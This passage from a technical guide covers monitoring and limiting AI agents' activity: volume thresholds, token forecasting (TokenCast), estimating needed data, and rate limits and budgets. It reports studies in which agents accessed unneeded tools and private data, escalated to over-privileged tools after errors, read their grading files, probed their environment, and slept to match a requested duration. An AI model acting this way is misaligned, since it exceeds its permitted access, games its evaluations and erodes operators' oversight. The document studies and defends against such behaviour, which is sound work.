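Setting the threshold on the logarithm of activity restores the 0.13% false-alarm rate, but the alarm then doesn't go off until a run reaches 20 times the median. When activity is this skewed, no threshold on volume alone is sensitive and also rarely raises false alarms.

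The result does not depend much on the choice of 1 for the log standard deviation. *TokenCast* analysed 288 coding runs by GPT-5.4, in which the median run used 234,000 tokens and the 90th percentile was 604,000. That corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 0.75, at which the 3-standard-deviation alert flags 1.9% of legitimate runs. The alert still flags 1.1% at a log standard deviation of one third, which is roughly the spread between repeated attempts at a typical problem.

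AWS's thresholds can be defended because they apply to cost metrics that an operator can average over many sessions, and averages are less skewed than single runs. Its anomaly detector also adapts to trends, although a moving baseline creates its own problems. The calculation is a reason not to apply the same thresholds to individual runs.

Another weakness of the standard deviation is that one bad run can raise the threshold enough for the next to go undetected. Suppose 1,000 legitimate runs average 50 calls with a standard deviation of 20, which puts the critical threshold at 110. Adding one runaway run of 15,000 calls to the baseline raises the standard deviation to about 473 and the threshold to about 1,480. The 99th percentile of the same runs would hardly change.

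### Borrowing from similar agents

A new agent has no past runs, but another agent may already do the same job. The monitor can use that agent's quantiles until the new one has built up its own record. This works best when both agents use the same model and surrounding software.

Token use depends heavily on the model. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same SWE-bench Verified problems. The gap remained on problems that every model solved, so failures alone don't explain it. The models also ranked in roughly the same order by token use on solved and unsolved problems. This suggests that an operator who borrows figures from another agent can adjust them by running both agents on a small set of shared tasks and scaling by the ratio of their usage.

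Scaling an estimate from one agent program to another is less reliable. *TokenCast* ran six models on the same software problems in two agent programs, DeepSeek Harness and OpenHands. The table gives the median run for three of the models.

| Model | Tokens, DeepSeek Harness | Tokens, OpenHands | Calls, DeepSeek Harness | Calls, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 245,400 | 314,500 | 21 | 20 |
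| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258,100 | **470,700** | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 526,000 | **211,500** | 22 | 15 |

Moving to OpenHands multiplied Claude Opus 4.6's token use by 1.8 and cut Qwen3.8-27B's by more than half, so no single conversion factor would work for both. The number of model calls barely changed for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so a forecast of calls probably transfers between agents better than a forecast of tokens.

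Comparing agents that are running at the same time cannot reveal a problem that most of them share. In the Hugging Face attack, more than half of the agents took part, so an agent that joined would have looked typical of its group.

### The agent's own forecast

An agent can inspect the files and tools it will work with, so it seems well placed to estimate how much work a task will take. Bai and colleagues tested this by giving each agent its usual tools but telling it to estimate the tokens a fix would take instead of making the fix. The agent could read the code and run existing tests. It then had to divide the job into stages, such as reading, debugging and verification, and estimate the input and output tokens for each. The instructions included one worked example.

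The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. At that correlation, a straight-line fit to the forecasts would explain about 15% of the variation between tasks. Every model also underestimated its use, especially of input tokens, where forecasts stayed low even when actual totals reached millions. Without the worked example, Sonnet 4.5's correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.14, and the underestimation got worse.

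Forecasting also adds to the cost. GPT-5.2's estimate cost less than 6% as much as the task, and Sonnet 4.5's cost 32% as much. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task.

A monitor has to correct forecasts using each agent's own record in the unit being forecast, rather than a standard multiplier, because agents don't all err in the same direction. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked newer agents to forecast how long a task would take and found that the forecasts were mostly too high. It is unclear whether this reversal of the low guesses seen with tokens comes from the different unit or the different models. GPT-4o, an older model, guessed too low even after finishing the work. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports that it claimed "30 seconds" for tasks that had run for ten minutes, and notes that models cannot predict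 slow tools, retries or debugging time.

Accepting the agent's forecast as U also creates a security problem, because the agent then sets its own limit, and an agent following hostile instructions could set a very high one. Even an honest forecast could become a target. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for a set time, and GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that they could classify on review, the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept. Agents that can match a requested duration might also learn to match their own forecasts, although the study did not test this. The monitor can still use the agent's forecast to tell large tasks from small ones if U comes from another source.

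### Calibrating a range on held-out runs

Agents are also overconfident when they estimate token use, giving ranges that are too narrow. *TokenCast* asked agents for the 5th and 95th percentiles of their token use, a range that should contain 90% of outcomes. The ranges they gave before starting a run contained only 52.7%.

A monitor can correct a range like this with held-out runs, which are finished, legitimate runs that played no part in building the forecast. For a monitor that cares only about the upper end, the procedure might go as follows:

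1. Set aside 99 runs and note the upper end that the method would have forecast for each.
2. Subtract that forecast from the actual number of calls. The result is positive if the run exceeded the forecast and negative if it did not.
3. Sort the 99 differences and take the 95th smallest.
4. Add that number to every future upper end.

If the 95th of the 99 differences is 40 calls, a raw upper end of 300 becomes 340. As with the largest of n runs, a new run that is like the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so its chance of landing above the 95th place is at most 5%. The runs must be held out because a model's errors are smaller on data it was fitted to, so a margin based on those errors would be too small.

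The technique is a form of conformal prediction. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds for any forecasting model if the held-out runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. New work, a new model or an attacker can break this condition. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the condition is hard to maintain within a run because each step depends on earlier ones. Calibrating on whole-run totals avoids that difficulty, but eight runs of the same task are not independent, so the monitor also needs runs from many different tasks.

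The guaranteed false alarm rate is an average over all runs. Suppose an agent does 900 lookups and 100 investigations, and the monitor wrongly flags 9 lookups and 41 investigations. The false alarm rate is 5% overall, but 1% for lookups and 41% for investigations. Calibrating each kind of task separately solves this if there are enough runs. Using ratios instead of differences also helps, because a margin of 40 calls is large for a lookup but small for an audit.

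### Forecasts revised during the run

*TokenCast*, published in September 2026, trains a model on recorded runs and updates the model's forecast as a new run proceeds. The paper's dataset contains 11,712 complete run records, or traces, from 240 tasks in software engineering, search, general knowledge and reading long documents.

The method treats a run as a series of segments, each made up of one or more consecutive model calls. It describes a segment with three numbers:

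- n, the number of calls
- g, how much longer the input is at the end of the segment than at the start
- b, the tokens left over after subtracting n times the input length at the start

If the segment starts with an input of L tokens, it costs n·L + b. The starting length is kept apart from the three numbers because it depends on what happened earlier. When a second segment follows a first, the pair combine into one longer segment with

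n = n₁ + n₂

g = g₁ + g₂

b = b₁ + b₂ + n₂·g₁

The term n₂·g₁ is the number of tokens used to reread what the first segment added to the history on every call in the second segment. We can see this by ignoring output tokens and splitting a 20-call run with the same growth as before into two halves of 10 calls.

| Segment | Starting input | n | g | b | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 10,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 90,000 | 190,000 |
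| Second half | 30,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 90,000 | 390,000 |
| Combined | 10,000 | 20 | 40,000 | 380,000 | 580,000 |

The two halves have the same three numbers, but the second uses twice as many tokens because it starts with a longer input. The combined b is 90,000 + 90,000 + 10 × 20,000 = 380,000. The calculation is exact, so the uncertainty comes from predicting the numbers for future segments.

*TokenCast* makes its forecasts with LightGBM, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. One model predicts the remaining tokens directly. Others predict the three numbers for the next segment, the state in which it will end, and the three numbers for everything after it. The composition rule then combines the two sets of numbers into a second forecast. A final model compares the two forecasts and makes a correction.

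The model for the later segments trains on predicted boundaries rather than true ones, because only predicted boundaries are available in a live run. Its training also gives more weight to errors in the number of calls when the input is long. These errors add up quickly, since a forecast that misses five calls at 30,000 tokens each is wrong by at least 150,000 tokens.

Separate models predict the 5th and 95th percentiles, which form the range, and held-out tasks determine how much to widen it. *TokenCast* widens the range by the same amount at each end. A monitor that detects only excess could calibrate the upper end separately.

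After each model call, the forecast of the total becomes the tokens already used plus a new forecast of the remainder. The most informative evidence at this stage is the input length of the last call, the number of unfinished items on the agent's plan, and the number of calls since it last made progress. All the updates in an average coding run take about 33 milliseconds together, so cost is no obstacle. (The same forecasts can stop a run that is heading over its budget.)

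Most of the benefit comes from the updates. The table shows the average error for GPT-5.4 on software problems, where runs averaged 475,600 tokens. The first column covers the whole run, and the second covers the tokens still to come.

| Forecast | Error before the run | Error after each call |
|---|---|---|
| Median of past runs | 179,000 | 130,000 |
| Agent's own forecast | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| *TokenCast* | 144,000 | **80,000** |

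Before the run, the trained model's error is 20% lower than if it simply quoted the past median, but its advantage over other forecasting methods is weaker. Across 24 combinations of model and task type, *TokenCast*'s error before execution was on average 2.2% higher than that of its best rival. This is a demanding comparison, because the best of the four rivals could differ for each combination. After each call, its error was 27.8% lower on average, and it beat every rival in all 24 combinations.

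Coverage follows the same pattern. In repeated runs of the same tasks, ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 82.0% when set before the run and 91.2% when set during it. The shortfall matters to a monitor that sets U before the agent starts. Only 5% of runs should exceed the upper end, but 9% do if the misses are split evenly between the two ends, and 18% do if they are all at the top. Calibration therefore improves a range but doesn't guarantee its coverage in practice. One possible reason for the shortfall is that each round of calibration used only about 48 tasks.

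A trained forecast is also less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of work. *TokenCast* was tested on assistant tasks from ten domains, with each domain in turn left out of training. On the omitted domain, its error in forecasting the remaining tokens was 47% higher than the agent's own. Adding 10 tasks from that domain to the training data made its error 9% lower than the agent's, and adding 20 made it 15% lower. An operator should probably collect at least 10 or 20 different tasks from a new kind of work before relying on the model.

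In one recorded run, GPT-5.4 had to repair a bug in a data-analysis library, and the forecast of its token use was revised as it worked. The initial forecast was 195,000 tokens, with a range of 105,000 to 334,000. It rose to 282,000 at call 14, when an incompatibility stopped the agent from reproducing the bug, and fell to 252,000 one call later, when the agent found a workaround and its checks passed. The run ended after 21 calls and 243,000 tokens, within the initial range. The agent used more than a third of those tokens after the checks had passed, while it reviewed its changes and prepared the submission.

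The revised forecast estimates how much the agent will use, which may be far more than the task should take. If an agent gets stuck in a loop, the calls that make no progress push the forecast up. If the monitor raised U to match, the ratio would stay close to 1 however long the loop lasted. The monitor should therefore keep the U it recorded before the run and compare each revised forecast with it. If even the lower end of the revised range is above the original U, the run is likely to exceed its expected volume, and the monitor can investigate before that happens. In the repair run, the lower end never came near 334,000 in the published forecasts, even when the agent was in difficulty.

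## Estimating how much data a task needs

A forecast of calls or tokens can miss a serious excess in the data an agent retrieves, because one query may return a single record or a whole table. Suppose a support agent has to refund one order. The job needs three records: the order, the payment and the customer's account. The agent makes its usual four calls, but one is an unfiltered query that returns 40,000 records, about 13,000 times as many as the job needs.

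Token counts would reveal the problem if all the records went into the model's context, but not if the agent ran the query from a script that saved the results to a file and printed only the three matching lines. The monitor therefore needs a separate estimate of how much data the task requires.

### Needed and accessed records

Let N be the set of records the task needs and A the set of records the agent accesses. A \ N is then the set of records the agent accessed without needing them, and vertical bars give the number of records in a set. Two measures compare the sets:

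excess share = |A \ N| / |A|

expansion = |A| / |N|

The table applies them to four ways of handling the refund.

| What the agent reads | Records accessed | Excess records | Excess share | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three needed records | 3 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Three records of a different customer | 3 | 3 | **100%** | 1 |
| All 30 of the customer's records | 30 | 27 | 90% | 10 |
| The whole table | 40,000 | 39,997 | 99.99% | **13,333** |

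Expansion depends only on the sizes of the sets, so it misses the agent that opened the wrong customer's records. The excess share catches that agent but is nearly the same for the last two rows. If A includes everything in N, the excess share equals 1 − 1/expansion, which quickly approaches 100% as expansion grows. A monitor should calculate both and also check how much of N the agent read. A single score that combines reading too little with reading too much, like the file-reading score in SWE-MISBEHAVIOR, can't show which one happened.

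Counting the data a database returns is usually more informative than counting the data it scans. A database may scan 40,000 rows to calculate an average but return only one number, in which case the agent has learned very little. If records have many fields, it is better to count fields than records, because a refund may need the payment's amount and status but not the customer's date of birth. Even a monitor that records only the size of each result can easily distinguish three records from 40,000, since at 500 bytes a record, three take up 1.5 kilobytes and 40,000 take up 20 megabytes.

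### Weighting by sensitivity

Reading 40,000 product codes may do less harm than reading one medical record. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, propose a way to weight private data that an agent sends to outside services in the arguments of its tool calls. The cost of each item is the product of three numbers:

- its sensitivity, from 1 for a contextual hint to 4 for health data, financial data and direct identifiers
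- its exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data agreement
- its necessity, which is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it does not

A call's score is the sum of the scores of the data items it sends. In one example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist, and the agent sends the weather service the name and full address of a cancer hospital. The name scores 4 because it implies a diagnosis, and the street address and postcode score 3 each, so the call scores 10. Sending only "New York, NY" would score 0.

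The same formula could weight data that an agent reads, but its scores need careful interpretation. Li and Xu varied the weights in 110 ways without changing the ranking of the privacy methods they compared. For individual calls, however, the correlation between the score and severity ratings from three language models was 0.04 at best, partly because the models rated nearly every call as serious. The score seems suitable for comparing agents but too weak as evidence against a single call. It also adds items separately, although a name and a diagnosis together reveal more than either does alone.

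Li and Xu also measured how often agents send a tool private data it doesn't need. They gave 20 everyday requests to three models from 2024. Under a default prompt, 81% to 88% of tool calls contained at least one unnecessary private item. Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced the rate to 36% for GPT-4o, 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 76% for Llama 3.3 70B. Every request contained personal information by design, so the rates for ordinary work are probably lower. Counting calls could not have detected the excess data, because it was inside calls that the task required.

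### Exploration before the agent knows what it needs

Agents often have to read some records to find out which ones matter. Suppose the refund request gives only a customer's name, and 12 customers share it. The agent opens all 12 accounts, identifies the right one, and reads the order and the payment, for a total of 14 records. In hindsight it needed only three, which gives an expansion of 4.7. But a competent worker would have had reason to use all 14, and by that standard the expansion is 1.

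By that standard, N can shrink during the run. Once the agent has found the right customer, it no longer needs the other 11 records. It never needed those customers' payment histories, since a name and an address were enough to tell them apart. A monitor can allow for this by counting a search through summaries as necessary, but access to a full record as necessary only for the customer the search identified.

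### Lists that people write

The most direct way to set N is to have a person write it down. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *OVERACT* for 720 requests in eight areas, including banking, healthcare and smart homes. Each area had six tools that returned different kinds of private data, and each request's label was the smallest set of tools that could satisfy it. Two people labelled the 240 original requests separately and agreed closely (kappa 0.91). Of their 22 disagreements, 14 were about how much related information a moderately specific request covered. The researchers then paraphrased the requests to make the other 480.

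Seven models attempted every request three times under each of six prompts, for a total of 90,720 runs. Expansion is the number of tools called divided by the number needed, so it does not measure how many records each tool returned. Under the ordinary prompt, it averaged 1.72 and ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3's figure is low partly because it left work undone, calling only 80% of the needed tools. Many requests needed just one tool, so the average excess was only about 0.7 calls per request, which would probably fall within the margin of a forecast of calls.

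Precise requests produced almost no excess, while vague ones had an expansion of 2.7. Part of that difference comes from the definition of N. The vague version of a request keeps the list of needed tools written for the precise version, so for "Give me an update on my finances" the only needed tool is the one that returns the checking-account balance. Looking up the savings balance as well counts as excess, although many users would want it.

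Zhang and colleagues checked their standard by asking people whether a user would have wanted each of 340 excess calls.

| Wording of the request | Share wanted | Share neutral | Share unwanted | Excess calls judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0.0% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 30 |
| Moderate | 7.6% | 13.3% | 79.0% | 105 |
| Vague | 15.6% | 20.5% | 63.9% | 205 |

The strict lists therefore overstate the excess for vague requests, but most of that excess remains after correcting for this. Half of the excess calls were "exploratory", meaning they fetched more information on the same subject as the request. Given these verdicts, a monitor should check what the agent was trying to find before excusing a call as exploratory.

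Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents overreach because leaving out a needed tool costs them more than calling an unneeded one. Let θ be the probability that the task needs a tool, c⁻ the cost of wrongly omitting it and c⁺ the cost of wrongly calling it. Calling the tool has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c⁺ and omitting it has an expected cost of θc⁻, so calling is the better choice when

θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)

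If an omission is nine times as bad as an unneeded call, the threshold is 0.1, so an agent should call a tool that it thinks has a 15% chance of being useful. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and have not shown that models work this way. The interpretation fits their finding that making the models' output more or less random had no detectable effect on the excess.

Written lists take time to make, and tasks can fail when a list omits data the tool needs. Li and Xu estimate that marking the necessary fields takes 5 to 15 minutes per tool, or 17 to 50 hours for 200 tools. Their software removes or coarsens private data that it classifies as unnecessary. When they tested it on 20 tasks with simulated services, four failed, all of them map tasks in which the software had removed an address that the tool needed but nobody had marked as necessary. A tool's list also can't specify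 which customer's record a particular refund needs.

### Permissions derived from the task

A rule can fill that gap by deriving permissions from the declared task. If the ticket reads "Refund order 4417", the rule can look up the order and follow its links to the payment and the customer's account. This takes little computation per run and identifies individual records. It fails when the request doesn't identify a starting record, as with the 12 customers who share a name, or when the agent finds something new during the work, such as a second card used to pay part of the bill.

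Derived permissions also have to be exact. The next table shows how Zhang and colleagues' prompts affected the seven models on average.

| Instruction to the agent | Expansion | Needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.72 | 93% |
| Use only the tools on an exact list | **0.96** | 95% |
| Do only what the user explicitly requests | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% |
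| Restate the request before acting | 1.74 | 96% |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |

The exact list was the only instruction that removed the excess without making agents skip needed tools. It shows the most that permissions can achieve, because whoever writes it must already know N. (Asking questions does badly in the last column because the test had nobody to answer them.) When the researchers added unneeded tools to the list, the agents' excess calls rose roughly in proportion. A loose set of permissions is therefore a poor estimate of N and may also increase the excess that the monitor is meant to detect.

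In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they have more permissions than they need. Each of the 544 scenarios offered six tools, any one of which could complete the task. Three were standard tools, and three had wider authority or exposed more data. The first call to each standard tool returned a temporary error, and later calls to it succeeded. A run counted as over-privileged if the agent used a wider tool before trying all three standard ones.

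Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%. GPT-5.2 did it in under 10% (53 scenarios), mostly after errors. It chose a wider tool 5 times before trying any standard tool, 13 times after trying one and 35 times after trying two. An operator who measures data access only while every service is working may therefore see much less excess than occurs during an outage.

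Another example from Yang and colleagues shows that a run that overreaches can make fewer tool calls than one that doesn't. Qwen3-4B had to correct the publication time of an article. After one error from the standard tool, the model used an administrator's override and finished in two calls. A version trained to prefer narrower tools got the same error, tried a different standard tool, retried it after a timeout and finished in three calls.

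Written limits do not reliably restrain agents either. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models two tests on skills, which are documents that tell an agent how to do a kind of job and what the job permits. The models stated their choices but executed nothing. In the first test, with 600 requests, they had to pick the narrowest sufficient skill from a library of 20, and they failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests. In the second, with 1,543 requests, they received the right skill, with its limits in plain language, and had to choose tools from an inventory of about 60. They went beyond the minimal set of tools on 43.8% to 61.2% of requests.

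The wording mattered here too. The failure rates in the next table come from the second test and include cases where the model chose nothing.

| Kind of request | Lowest fail rate | Highest fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The minimal tools are clear | 4.5% | 50.9% |
| The request mentions several targets | 12.2% | 68.0% |
| The request is near the limit of the skill | 71.1% | 96.0% |
| A broader tool needs fewer details from the agent | 75.0% | **97.8%** |

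Li and colleagues count any tool outside the minimal set as over-privileged, even a harmless one, and they don't count a choice that is too narrow as a failure. Both rules affect the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was over-privileged on 56.0% of requests in their second test, but in about 14 of Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios, or 2.6%. Because the rates for one model differ this much, an operator has to measure excess on the agent's own tasks rather than rely on a benchmark's rate.

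### Resources common to repeated runs

The third way to determine N, which requires no list or rule, is to have the agent do the same task several times, keep the successful runs, and treat whatever all of them used as needed. Bühler and colleagues recorded the data this method requires, namely the commands, files and hosts that agents used in three runs of each of 77 tasks, though they did not calculate a needed set from it.

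In all three runs of their bibliography task, the agent contacted the scholarly databases Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. In one run it also contacted DBLP and the search engines DuckDuckGo and Bing. All three runs passed the tests, so the method would put the first three hosts in N and treat the others as possible excess. But the guidance supplied with the task mentions neither OpenAlex nor Semantic Scholar. The agent used them out of habit, and the method would wrongly count them as needed.

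The method can also make N too small. If one run checks the references at Crossref and another checks them at PubMed, the runs share no host, although each needed one. Bühler and colleagues measure how similar runs are by comparing proportions, but this misses differences in volume. A run that contacts the same hosts twice as often has the same proportions and counts as identical.

Repeating a task also takes a lot of time and computation. The 693 runs took 65 hours and used around 2 billion tokens, or nearly 3 million per run. An operator can't refund the same order three times, so the agent needs a test copy of the system for repeated runs.

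Keeping only successful runs does not remove the excess. Bühler and colleagues inspected 88 task-model pairs in which all three runs had passed, and found activity unrelated to the task in 16. The agent had used the network in ways nobody requested in eight pairs, read the files that graded its work in six, and explored its surroundings in five (some pairs showed more than one). DeepSeek V4 Flash accounted for 11 of the 16, including all six cases of reading the grading files. If an agent reads those files in every run, the method will classify them as needed.

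### When the baseline is already excessive

These results are a problem for a monitor that learns its expected volume from past behaviour. Suppose the agent has made 1,000 refunds, reading between 3 and 14 records in 980 of them and the whole table in the other 20. If the monitor sets U at the 99th percentile, U is 40,000, and the next run that reads the whole table has a scale ratio of 1. Setting U at the 95th percentile would catch that run, because U would be at most 14. But if the agent had read the whole table 60 times instead of 20, that threshold would fail too.

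In general, a threshold at the 99th percentile stops working once more than 1% of past runs were excessive, and one at the 95th percentile once more than 5% were. Most of the models in these experiments overreached far more often than that. The experiments counted unneeded tools and private details, not whole tables, so the rates don't carry over directly, but they suggest that an operator should not assume an agent's past runs were free of overreach.

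Removing faulty runs from the baseline won't solve this, because the refunds succeeded and nobody had a reason to report them. Comparing the agent with other agents may not help either, because they often overreach in the same way. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of models and found that, on average, both models called 76% of the unneeded tools that either one called.

The monitor needs some estimate of N that doesn't come from what agents did. A person can work out N for a sample of past runs. If the most records that any of 19 audited refunds needed is 14, a similar new refund has at most a 5% chance of needing more, so U can be set to 14 regardless of how many records the agent has been reading. A cap on rows could then enforce that limit. At ten minutes per refund, the audit takes about three hours. For open-ended work such as a fraud investigation, two auditors may disagree about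 N, and the agent's own past may be the only baseline available. That baseline can show that the agent has started reading something new, but not whether it needed what it was reading before.

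## Setting limits for each agent

A limit determines what happens if an agent does more than forecast. A rate limit caps activity per unit of time, while a budget caps the total a run may use, however slowly. Many services that agents call already have rate limits, mainly to protect themselves from overload. An operator who wants to contain a runaway agent also needs budgets, and has to decide how high to set them and what should happen when an agent reaches one.

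### Limits on pace

The simplest rate limit uses a fixed window. The software counts the calls in each clock minute and refuses any beyond a set number, such as 60. An agent can still make 120 calls in two seconds without breaking the limit, with 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next. A sliding window prevents this by counting the calls in the 60 seconds before each new call, so no 60-second period can contain more than 60 calls. It needs slightly more memory because the software must store the times of recent calls.

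Neither kind of window suits agents well. An agent may make 10 to 50 calls within seconds for one task and then none for minutes, according to *How to Rate Limit AI Agents Beyond Request Counts*, a guide from Zuplo, which sells rate-limiting software. A window that allows 50 calls a minute to accommodate these bursts also allows 72,000 calls a day.

A token bucket limits the size of a burst and the long-run pace separately. Its tokens are permits to make a call, not the tokens a model reads. The bucket holds at most b permits and gains r permits a minute. Each call uses one, and if the bucket is empty, the call waits or fails. Over t minutes, an agent can therefore make at most b + r·t calls. The table shows how a bucket with b = 50 and r = 10 handles three bursts of 40 calls.

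| Minute | Permits available | Calls attempted | Calls allowed | Permits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | **20** | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

This bucket allows the same burst of 50 calls as the window but only 14,450 calls in a day. It would have held the accounting agent to about 650 calls in an hour and cut its $50,000 bill to around $2,200. But it would not have stopped the loop. Between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, the bucket allows 37,850 calls, which would have cost about $126,000.

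A concurrency cap limits how many calls or subagents can be active at once. It controls pace only indirectly, since an agent limited to five calls at a time can make 9,000 calls an hour if each takes two seconds, but only 300 if each takes a minute. The cap is most useful for subagents, because it stops one agent from running several hundred of them at once.

### Slow loops

A loop that stays below a rate limit can run until somebody notices it. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) relays the case of a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill, or about $178 an hour. An hourly limit has to leave room for busy hours, so an operator could easily have justified one of $200. If spending was steady, that limit would never have stopped the loop, while a $500 budget for the whole run would have stopped it in about three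 hours.

Zuplo's *API Cost Protection* describes a larger case, reported in the trade publication SD Times. A company's contract-review service cost $1.58 per document. One Friday evening in early 2026, an agent hit a timeout and started retrying. By Monday, it had run each of about a thousand contracts through the service more than a thousand times, costing $1.6 million in total, without exceeding its rate limits.

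If those figures are right, the agent made four or five calls a second overall, but only one attempt every three or four minutes on any one contract. A budget of five attempts per contract would have kept the bill under $8,000.

### Limits on new destinations

A limit can also apply to breadth, which rises quickly when an agent sweeps through a network or a customer database. In 2002, Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard's research labs proposed such a limit, called the virus throttle, to slow the spread of computer viruses. An ordinary computer mostly reconnects to machines it has contacted recently, but an infected one tries to reach as many different machines as it can. The throttle lets connections to recent contacts through immediately and queues all others, releasing them at a slow, fixed rate.

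An operator could apply the same idea to an agent by remembering its last five destinations and allowing one new destination a minute. An agent that needs three scholarly databases would be delayed by about two minutes. If each customer account counts as a destination, an agent would need 28 days to read 40,000 of them. The queue of delayed requests also works as an alarm, since it stays short for the first agent and grows to thousands for the second. The weakness is that the limit also slows legitimate work covering many records. An audit of 400 orders would take nearly seven hours unless the operator exempted the orders named in the declared task.

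The next table compares the limits on three hypothetical runs: a fast loop that keeps calling the same tool, a slow loop that does the same, and a sweep through customer records.

| Limit | Fast loop, 250 calls a minute | Slow loop, 1 call a minute | Sweep, 50 new records a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, 60 calls a minute | Slows it to 60 a minute | No effect | No effect |
| Token bucket, 50 permits plus 10 a minute | Slows it to 10 a minute after a burst | No effect | Slows it to 10 a minute after a burst |
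| Five calls at once | No effect if calls are quick | No effect | No effect if calls are quick |
| One new destination a minute | No effect | No effect | Slows it to 1 a minute |
| Budget of 470 calls | Stops it after 2 minutes | Stops it after 8 hours | Stops it after 9 minutes |

Only the budget ends all three runs, but the other limits are still worth having. They reduce the damage an agent can do before a person reacts, and a fast agent can do a lot within 470 calls.

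### Choosing the number

A low limit stops legitimate runs and a high one lets runaways continue, so the best limit depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a share p of runs are runaways that continue until they reach the limit L. Each runaway call costs w, and each legitimate run that the limit wrongly stops costs c, in repeated work and staff time. The expected cost per run is

(1 − p)·c·S(L) + p·w·L

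where S(L) is the share of legitimate runs that need more than L calls. Let f be the density of legitimate runs, so that f(L) is roughly the share that need exactly L calls. Raising the limit by one call rescues about that share of runs, which saves (1 − p)·c·f(L). It also lets every runaway make one more call, which costs p·w. At the best limit the two are equal:

(1 − p)·c·f(L) = p·w

If the density has a single peak, this equation can have two solutions, one where the density is rising and one where it is falling. The first is a local maximum of the cost, so the operator needs the second.

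In an invented example, the number of calls in a legitimate run follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 40 and a log standard deviation of 0.7. One run in 1,000 is a runaway, and wrongly stopping a run costs $20. If each runaway call costs $0.05, the best limit is about 470 calls, which stops 1 legitimate run in 4,600. At $5 per call, the best limit falls to about 190, which stops 1.3% of legitimate runs. The table gives the expected cost per 1,000 runs for several limits.

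| Limit | Legitimate runs stopped | Total cost at $0.05 a call | Total cost at $5 a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | $1,910 | $2,400 |
| 190 | 13 | $270 | **$1,210** |
| 300 | 2 | $55 | $1,540 |
| 470 | 0.2 | **$28** | $2,350 |
| 1,000 | Almost none | $50 | $5,000 |

In this example, the upper end of the expected volume, U, is about 127 calls if the operator sets it at the 95th percentile. The two limits then correspond to scale ratios of 3.7 and 1.5. The earlier threshold of 10 would allow 1,265 calls, which is too many at either price.

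The runaway rate p is hard to estimate because runaways are rare. An operator who has seen none in 1,000 runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%. But the limit is not very sensitive to p. At $0.05 a call, raising p tenfold lowers the best limit from about 470 calls to about 310. The far tail of f is a bigger worry, since an operator with a few hundred past runs has probably never seen a legitimate run of 470 calls and must rely on an assumed distribution.

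If a runaway call costs more than about $250, the cheapest limit in this example is zero, so the agent should not do this work unattended. Commands that can delete a production database probably belong in this category.

Ye and Tan measured how limits affected token use and the share of problems solved on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and asked for revisions. With no token limit and up to six rounds, the agents used an average of 34,606 tokens per problem and solved 60.0% of the problems. With a budget of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds and regular messages about what remained, they averaged 3,461 tokens per problem and solved 52.9%.

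The difference in success was not statistically significant, but with only 70 problems the test could easily have missed a real loss. If the measured difference is real, the limits saved about 436,000 tokens for each solution lost. The token budget probably had little effect, because average use was below 50,000 even without limits. The cap on rounds and the messages to the agents seem more likely to explain the results.

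### Dividing a budget between agents

The operator also has to decide whose activity counts toward a limit. Zuplo's *Never Ship an MCP Server Without a Rate Limit* (2026) describes two per-user limits. Sentry, an error-tracking company, allows each user 60 requests a minute through its tool server for agents, and a customer reported that three or four parallel runs under one user used this up within seconds. On the code-hosting site GitHub, an agent reached its user's limit of 5,000 requests an hour about two minutes into a conversation. With a per-user limit, one agent can use up the allowance and block the user's other agents, or the user.

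If a limit applies only to the run, an agent can get a fresh allowance by starting another run or a subagent. Ten subagents limited to 470 calls each can make 4,700 calls for a task that should take at most 470. The operator should set limits on the agent, the run and the parent, and allow a call only if it is within all three limits.

As a basic rule, subagents' budgets must sum to no more than their parent's. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs and dividing the rest equally or in proportion to the expected work. For example, a parent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 and divide the rest among three subagents in the ratio 3:2:1, giving them 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the first finishes after using 25,000, its other 20,000 go back into the shared reserve, which rises to 30,000. Otherwise, a subagent that does little would keep tokens that others need.

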